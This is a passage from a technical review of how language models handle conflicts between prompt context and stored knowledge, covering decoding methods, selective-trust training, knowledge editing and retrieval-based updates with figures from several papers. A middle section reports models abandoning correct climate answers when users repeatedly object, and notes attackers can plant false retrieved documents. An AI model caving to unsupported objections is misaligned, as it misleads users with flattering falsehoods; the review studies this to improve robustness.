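1. If both runs give similar probabilities and the one without the context has a clear favourite, use the run without the context.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the context has a clear favourite, use that run.
3. If neither rule applies, use a method similar to CAD.

The third rule decided only 1% to 2% of tokens, so almost all of the benefit came from choosing one run or the other. On the test questions, NWCAD scored 26 to 42 percentage points higher than CAD, depending on the model.

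NWCAD improves little on ordinary decoding when the passage is misleading. In a sample of 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with the passage and ordinary decoding, and 31% with the passage and NWCAD. NWCAD avoids the extra errors that CAD causes but prevents few of those caused by the passage itself, because its first rule protects the stored answer only when the passage makes little difference, and a convincing false passage makes a large one.

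Both methods need the model's scores, so people who use a model only through a company's interface usually can't apply them. For this reason, Tao and Agrawal could not test NWCAD on GPT-5.2. JuICE and steering require even more access because they work inside the model.

#### Adjusting the balance by confidence

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduces CK-PLUG, a decoding method that can favour either source. It first measures how the context affects the model's uncertainty:

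confidence gain = H₀ − H_c

H₀ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities without the context, and H_c is the entropy with it. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and grows as the probability spreads over several. If the context makes the model less certain, the gain is negative, and CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict. It then gives each of the leading candidates a new score:

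score = α log p₀ + (1 − α) log(p_c / p₀)

Here p₀ is the token's probability without the context and p_c is its probability with it. Only the stored knowledge counts at α = 1, and only the change made by the context counts at α = 0. At α = 0.5, p₀ cancels out, so the ranking is the same as in ordinary decoding.

On altered passages from Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B had a memorization ratio of 43.5% with ordinary decoding, 9.9% with α = 0 and 71.9% with α = 1. On edits from MQuAKE, the strongest setting, α = 0, raised the share of answers that matched the edit from 18.7% to 42.1%, so most edits were still not applied. The share that matched the old fact fell only from 17.9% to 15.5%, and at least 42% of answers matched neither.

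The user has to choose α. *Parameters vs. Context* recommends favouring the context when the model is out of date or the documents are good, and favouring memory when the documents are noisy or may be malicious. There is also an automatic setting:

α = H_c / (H₀ + H_c)

This formula makes the automatic setting a poor choice for knowledge editing. CK-PLUG intervenes only when H_c is larger than H₀, so α is always above 0.5 and the adjustment favours the stored answer. In the London Bridge example, H₀ is 0.28 bits and H_c is 0.96 bits, so α is 0.78 and the probability of "Arizona" falls from 38% to about 15%.

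The automatic setting suits search systems better, because a retrieved document that leaves the model less certain may well be a bad one. On four tasks with documents retrieved from Wikipedia, it changed four models' accuracy by −1.4 to +6.4 points, and most changes were improvements.

### Training models when to trust the context

Training changes the model itself, so users don't need a special prompt or access to its scores. Some training methods aim to make models follow the context more. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains a model to prefer answers based on an altered passage over "stubborn" answers based on the real facts. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, including some whose passages contradict common sense. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also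 uses reinforcement learning, but to make models rely on their own knowledge when the context is misleading.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should neither always trust the information in their prompts nor always ignore it. A model that ignores all of it will do well on a test of resistance to false hints, but it will also miss good information. The paper's benchmark, MIST, therefore presents each of 1,000 questions in four ways: alone, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with irrelevant text. The hints are written as, for example, a search result, a lecture note or an answer key.

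The main measure is the flip rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the misleading hint but incorrectly with it. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Small open models mostly had higher rates.

#### How SCOPE works

To lower the flip rate, the researchers developed a training method called SCOPE:

1. Find questions that the model answers correctly alone but incorrectly with a misleading hint.
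2. Save a correct response and the misled response, including the reasoning in both.
3. Pair these two responses with all four versions of the prompt.
4. Train the model to prefer the correct response, giving each version of the prompt equal weight.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of responses. For a prompt z, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, it minimizes

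L = −log σ(β [log(π(r⁺ | z) / π₀(r⁺ | z)) − log(π(r⁻ | z) / π₀(r⁻ | z))])

π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correct response more strongly than the original did. The constant β scales the difference.

The researchers compared SCOPE against a warning in the prompt, fine-tuning on the correct responses alone, and DPO on only the misleading prompts. The training questions differed from those in MIST. The table shows accuracy and flip rate for Llama-3.2-3B.

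| Method | Question alone | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| DPO on misleading prompts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

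The fourth row is a clear example of training that led a model to disregard its prompt. After training on misleading hints alone, Llama answered correctly 70.9% of the time without a hint but only 56.4% of the time with a correct one. SCOPE used the same kind of response pairs without this problem, so the mix of training prompts evidently matters.

The same training on misleading hints did much less harm to Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with a correct hint fell only from 98.1% to 95.4%. SCOPE reduced Qwen's flip rate from 35.0% to 16.3%. It reduced Llama's by only about a third, although the paper concludes that SCOPE roughly halves the flip rate in both model families.

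A simple warning also achieved most of the reduction, lowering the flip rate to 18.3% for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama. SCOPE's main advantage was that it did not lower accuracy on the other three versions of the prompt. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the small differences between methods may be due to chance.

SCOPE's results also don't show whether a model will accept a genuine update. The preferred response is the correct one whatever the prompt contains, and the model has usually already produced it without any context. Training therefore never requires the model to replace a stored answer that used to be right. MIST excludes current news and other facts that change, which are the main reason for editing a model's knowledge. A model trained this way might become more likely to reject a true edit.

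#### Limits of reinforcement learning

Training on one kind of conflict can weaken a model on another. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on conflicts between documents and on conflicts between the context and the model's memory. The scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the expected ones.

| Training | Conflicts between documents | Conflicts with memory |
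|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Documents first, then memory | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Memory first, then documents | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

When the model trained on the two kinds of task in sequence, it did better on whichever came last. ReCon mixes them and monitors how strongly each is changing the model. When one falls behind, ReCon has the model retry failed attempts at that kind of task from a point where its uncertainty rose sharply. A version that restarted each attempt from the beginning scored only 76.3 on conflicts with memory, so the choice of restarting point seems to matter.

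Reinforcement learning also can't reward an answer that the model never tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrated this with small models trained from scratch on a text game. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

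π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three, so the hammer becomes the better choice after the second failure. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to the true probabilities. After training, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training made the models choose the better option more often in both cases, but did not make them more stubborn in general.

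But when the models had rarely seen anyone switch to the hammer, reinforcement learning usually made switching even rarer, because they kept earning rewards with the key. The training compares attempts in groups, and the model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer successfully. The model had an even chance of learning to switch in runs where about 35 such groups were expected.

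Suppose a model follows a prompted fact in 1% of its attempts, and each group has 16 attempts. The chance that a group has at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so getting 35 such groups would take about 235 groups in total. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models and varies with the training settings, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a developer should probably get the model to follow the prompt some of the time first, for instance with better wording, and then use reinforcement learning.

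### Should a model defer to its prompt?

Some researchers train models to follow their context more and others train them to follow it less, partly because they disagree about the goal. A model that always follows its context is easy to update but also easy to mislead.

One argument for deferring to the prompt is that some tasks are about the text itself. If someone asks for the terms of a contract, the model should report them even if they are unusual. Deference is also necessary for events that happened after training ended, because the model can't confirm them from what it learned. If it accepts only what it can confirm, it will reject true news, as ChatGPT did when it disputed María Corina Machado's Nobel Peace Prize. Deference also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a company's chatbot gives the wrong refund period, the company can look for the error in the prompt and fix it there.

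These arguments depend on the context being reliable, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does too. Search results can be wrong, and an attacker can plant false documents. Users can also be mistaken, and models often agree with them anyway.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on this problem, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). But when users repeatedly challenged the answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*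 (2026). That would put those 15 models below 60% if they started at about 90%.

This is strong evidence against deferring to whoever spoke last, but weaker evidence against following documents, because a user who says "that's wrong" for the third time adds almost no new information. In the game with the locked chest, by contrast, each failure of the key is new evidence, so the model should become more willing to switch.

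Prompt edits are also less reliable when models give in to users, as Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test showed. A developer who wants edits to last therefore needs a model that defers to the system prompt but resists unsupported objections from users.

Sun and colleagues conclude in *Task Matters* that always following the context and always trusting memory are both harmful, because different tasks need different sources of knowledge. A model should also consider where the text comes from, deferring most to facts that a developer has checked and put in the system prompt, and least to an unknown web page or a user's unsupported contradiction. Prompt-conditioned SDF shows that training can teach a model to accept facts in one marked part of the prompt.

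Tests of selective trust should therefore include true updates that contradict the model's training, alongside false documents and repeated objections. Without the updates, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answers.

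## When is a prompt edit better than a change to the weights?

Only developers with access to a model's weights can choose between editing the weights and editing the prompt. A weight edit may suit a few stable facts that the model should give in every conversation. When there are many facts, or they keep changing, storing them as text and adding the relevant ones to the prompt has worked better in tests so far.

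Developers who store a fact as text can correct it, delete it or give it to another model at any time. If they edit the weights instead, they have to repeat the edits when they switch to a newer model, and they may have to restore the old weights to undo one. But weight edits last from one prompt to the next, and SDF showed that facts trained into the weights can hold up better when someone disputes them.

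### Selective Contextual Reasoning

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, compared ten editing methods with a prompt-based method of their own, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which requires no training:

1. Store each new fact as a sentence.
2. When a question arrives, use a retriever to find the stored sentences closest to it in meaning.
3. Have the model pick the sentence that fits the question, or reply that none is relevant.
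4. Have the model answer with the chosen sentence in the prompt, or without any added text.

The third step is there because a question can resemble an edit without being affected by it. For example, one edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A question about his mother closely resembles that edit, but its answer should stay the same.

The researchers made hundreds of edits one after another and tested the model at the end. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after 839 edits, each introducing a false fact about a popular subject. WISE stores edits in a separate set of parameters, while GRACE stores internal states and reuses one when a new prompt produces nearly the same state.

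| Method | Edit success | Generality | Specificity | Ripple effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

GRACE did slightly better than SCR on the original questions but almost always failed on reworded versions. SCR was the only method with high scores on the first three measures. It was less reliable with an older model, Llama 2 7B, where its edit success on the same facts was 52.3%.

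SCR's low score on ripple effects may partly reflect errors in the test. In an example from the paper, the expected answer for the citizenship of "Di Caprio" is still the United States, although the edit changed it to Syria. A model that recognised the alternative spelling and applied the edit would be marked wrong.

The comparison also disadvantages some of the weight-editing methods, because He et al. list ROME and MEMIT as unsuited to long series of separate edits. They did not compare SCR with other prompt-based methods, so the results do not show how much SCR's selection step contributes.

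### Abilities lost as weight edits accumulate

In June 2026, He, Song and Sun returned to the question with other researchers. Their paper, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), measured how performance changes as edits accumulate. The table shows edit success for Llama 3.1 8B on zsRE.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SCR |
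|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% | 97% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% | 85% |
| 1,301 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 84% |

ROME fell to 2% after 50 edits, while MEMIT held up for 500 edits and then collapsed. Although SCR doesn't change the model's weights, it also declined because its retriever had more facts to choose from.

The researchers also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems before and after editing. Its average accuracy was 53.5% before editing. With ROME, it fell to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With MEND, which uses a second trained network to calculate the weight changes, it fell to zero after 10 edits. After 100 ROME edits, the model also scored zero on multiple-choice science questions. Guessing would get about a quarter of these right, so the model was probably no longer producing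 usable answers.

AlphaEdit was an exception, with accuracy on the mathematics problems still at 53.1% after 100 edits. The claim in the paper's abstract that weight editing "consistently" damages core abilities is therefore too strong for AlphaEdit's reasoning scores. But AlphaEdit did cause other damage. After all the zsRE edits, only 1.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were word for word the same as before, compared with 46% for SCR. AlphaEdit also failed almost completely in long series of edits on Llama 2 and Mistral.

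### How a small weight change could cause a large distortion

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token's hidden representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The points for many different texts form a cloud that is wide in some directions and extremely thin in others, like a pancake. Moving a point slightly in a wide direction makes little difference, but the same movement in a very thin direction could push it out of the cloud.

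The researchers measure this as a relative change:

R = (change caused by the edit in one direction) / (typical variation in that direction)

Suppose an edit moves a representation by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the typical variation is 10 in the first direction and 0.0001 in the second, R is 0.001 in the first and 100 in the second. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the widest direction has about four million times the variation of the thinnest. Further edits can add to the distortion. If they all move the representation the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

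The argument does not show that the model uses the thin directions for anything important, and the measurements give some reason to doubt it. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at layer 5, and it averaged about 339 for all three methods. Yet AlphaEdit could make 1,000 edits, while ROME could not make 50. MEND distorted at most 14 directions this much in any measured layer, but it failed soonest. The distortion from a single edit therefore poorly predicts which method will collapse.

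Over a series of edits, distortion correlated negatively with edit success for ROME (−0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). But distortion grows and edit success falls as edits accumulate, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers describe their theory as a testable hypothesis.

### Cost per question

SCR makes each answer slower because the model has to select a fact first. With 1,000 stored facts, Ren and colleagues measured 1.75 seconds per question for SCR and 0.83 seconds for AlphaEdit. Adding a fact took almost no time with SCR and about 14 seconds with AlphaEdit.

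The time AlphaEdit spends on one edit therefore equals the time it saves on

14.07 / (1.75 − 0.83) ≈ 15 questions

For 1,000 edits, that is about 15,000 questions, which a busy service could receive in a day. Speed alone would then favour the weight edit. But AlphaEdit, the weight edit, gave the new answer in 74% of cases at 1,000 edits, compared with 85% for SCR.

### Facts that change repeatedly

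A weight edit normally replaces one answer with another, which works poorly for facts that have different answers at different times. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested such facts by collecting 513 dated records of events from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes of chief executive. They used three models whose training data ended in 2023. The next table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model whose weights they tried changing.

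| Method | Events before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

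In one series of records, the world's richest person changes from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault again and back to Musk between January and June 2024. The model edited with WISE answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates. Liu and colleagues conclude that later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

WISE's edits may have had no effect, which would explain the example equally well. WISE's overall scores are almost the same as the unchanged model's. Musk held the title at the start of 2024, just after the model's training data ended, so the model may have given his name without any editing.

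Retrieval solved most of the questions about a single date. It did much worse when the answer required several records, such as a list of everyone who was the richest person at some point in 2024. Ordinary retrieval supplied only four records per question, so it could easily miss Bezos, who appears in just one record.

The model did poorly on events before 2024 because the stored records began that year and the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts. A prompt that also let it use its own knowledge might have avoided much of this loss.

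Chronos, the researchers' own method, finds records by both meaning and date, asks the model to add relevant events from memory, and puts everything in chronological order. Without the step that draws on memory, GPT-4o's accuracy on events before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The retriever ranks records by

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−d/180)

where d is the number of days between the record and the period in the question. This formula favours nearby dates, but a fact stays true until something replaces it. Musk was the richest person on 20 August 2025, and the record that shows this is from 8 June 2024, 438 days earlier. The exponential term is only 0.09 for that record, compared with 0.89 for Larry Ellison's brief rise to first place three weeks after the date in question. Chronos can still answer correctly if it retrieves both records, but a title that changed hands more often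 would make this harder. A developer could avoid the problem by storing an end date with each fact.

### Weight edits also depend on the context

Text in the prompt can bring back a fact that a weight edit was meant to replace. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark that measures this effect. It uses 21,782 edits from CounterFact, such as one that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player. For each edit, the researchers chose distinctive words connected in Wikidata to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and GPT-4o mini wrote a short sentence containing each word. One sentence for Jordan mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation, but not basketball.

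They placed these sentences before the edited statement and let the model continue. An edit counted as successful only if the continuation included the new answer and did not mention the old one. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits.

| Preceding sentence | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
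| Contains a word related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Contains a word related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

A sentence that named the old answer roughly halved MEMIT's success rate. This may overstate the problem, because an answer that called Jordan a soccer player and added that he once played basketball would count as a failure. The last row shows that merely mentioning the new answer made the unedited model give it 40% of the time.

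The old fact returned more often when the sentence came from the user. In a test with shorter continuations, MEMIT's success rate with sentences containing a word related to the old answer was 86.5% outside the chat format and 73.9% in a user's message. With random sentences in the user's message, the rate was 87.4%, so the content of the sentence mattered.

CoRE, the researchers' remedy, changes how MEMIT searches for an edit. MEMIT looks for an internal value that produces the new answer after several general openings. CoRE uses openings that contain the subject, the old answer and the new answer, so the edit has to work despite these distractions. It also adds a penalty when the openings lead to different hidden representations:

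penalty = (λ / LD) Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the representations after two different openings. The sum covers every pair of openings in each of L layers, D is the length of a representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CoRE helped in every condition, but a sentence naming the old answer still caused many failures.

MEMIT scored 90.9% after 1,000 edits, while Ren and colleagues reported zero after the same number. Park and colleagues also found only a small loss of general ability, from an average of 49.9 to 47.1 on five tests. The datasets differed, but so did the way the edits were applied. Park and colleagues probably made them in one batch, as MEMIT's designers intended, while Ren and colleagues made them one at a time. Developers who know all their edits in advance may therefore get much better results by applying them together.

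### Facts tied to the passage that taught them

A model trained on a whole passage may recall a fact from it only when the prompt includes the text that came before that fact. Suppose the passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later says that he won the 2022 World Cup. The trained model may be unable to say what Messi won in 2022 unless the prompt also includes the sentence about his birth. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models recalled facts from late in a passage less well than facts from its beginning, with scores up to 56% lower.

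The researchers then put the original preceding text back into the prompt, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer almost recovered. The model had therefore learned the fact but could not easily produce it without that text.

Zhou and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified model after one training step. The step links the answer to everything the model attends to, including irrelevant text, and the link is too weak when part of that text is missing.

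Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. Before any training, a model predicts the later sentences of a passage more easily because it has read the earlier ones. The later sentences therefore produce a smaller training loss, so the model appears to need less training on them than it actually needs. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

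Simple fixes did not work well. Splitting the passage into separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because it was no longer clear whom words such as "he" referred to. Training on reworded passages lowered scores throughout. Zhou and colleagues had more success with COIN, which trains the model to make similar predictions from the full passage and from only the last few words. It reduced the decline between early and late facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. Wu and colleagues randomly change the apparent position of the preceding text during training so that the model relies on it less, which improved recall with five editing methods.

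### A service with 10,000 changed facts

Suppose a company needs its model to use 10,000 changed facts. At 15 tokens per fact, including them all would add 150,000 tokens to every prompt, and full IKE prompts would need millions. A retriever therefore has to choose a few facts for each question, and its misses add to the failures of context integration. If the retriever finds the right fact 95% of the time, and the model then uses it 95% of the time, the share of updated answers is

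0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%

Out of 10,000 questions about changed facts, about 975 would not get the updated answer. Improving the retriever's accuracy to 99% would raise the share that do from 90% to 94%. Adding a separate selection step, like the one in SCR, would instead lower it to 86% if that step was also right 95% of the time.

A 95% success rate may be optimistic for such a large collection, since SCR's edit success had already fallen to 84% with 1,301 facts. Retrieving more candidates can help. In a test with 1,000 stored facts, edit success rose from 76% with one candidate to 91% with five, then fell to 88% with ten.

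The retriever also has to avoid adding facts to unrelated questions. Suppose the service receives 100,000 questions, of which 2,000 concern changed facts. At a success rate of 90%, about 200 of those 2,000 would get a wrong or outdated answer. If irrelevant facts made 1% of the other 98,000 answers wrong, that would add 980 errors. Specificity can therefore matter more than edit success when most questions are unrelated to the edits.

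Ren and colleagues found that adding weight edits (AlphaEdit) to a retrieval method (SCR), as a company might do to cover facts that the retriever misses, did not raise the overall success rate. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit alone succeeded 74% of the time, SCR alone 85%, and the two together 85%. The combination would have succeeded about 96% of the time if the methods' failures were independent and either method could make up for the other. The score for ripple effects also fell from 46% to 30%. The weight edits may have made the model worse at reasoning with the retrieved text.

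Retrieval makes mistakes easier to trace, because developers can check whether the right fact reached the prompt. After thousands of weight edits, it is much harder to tell which edit caused a wrong answer.
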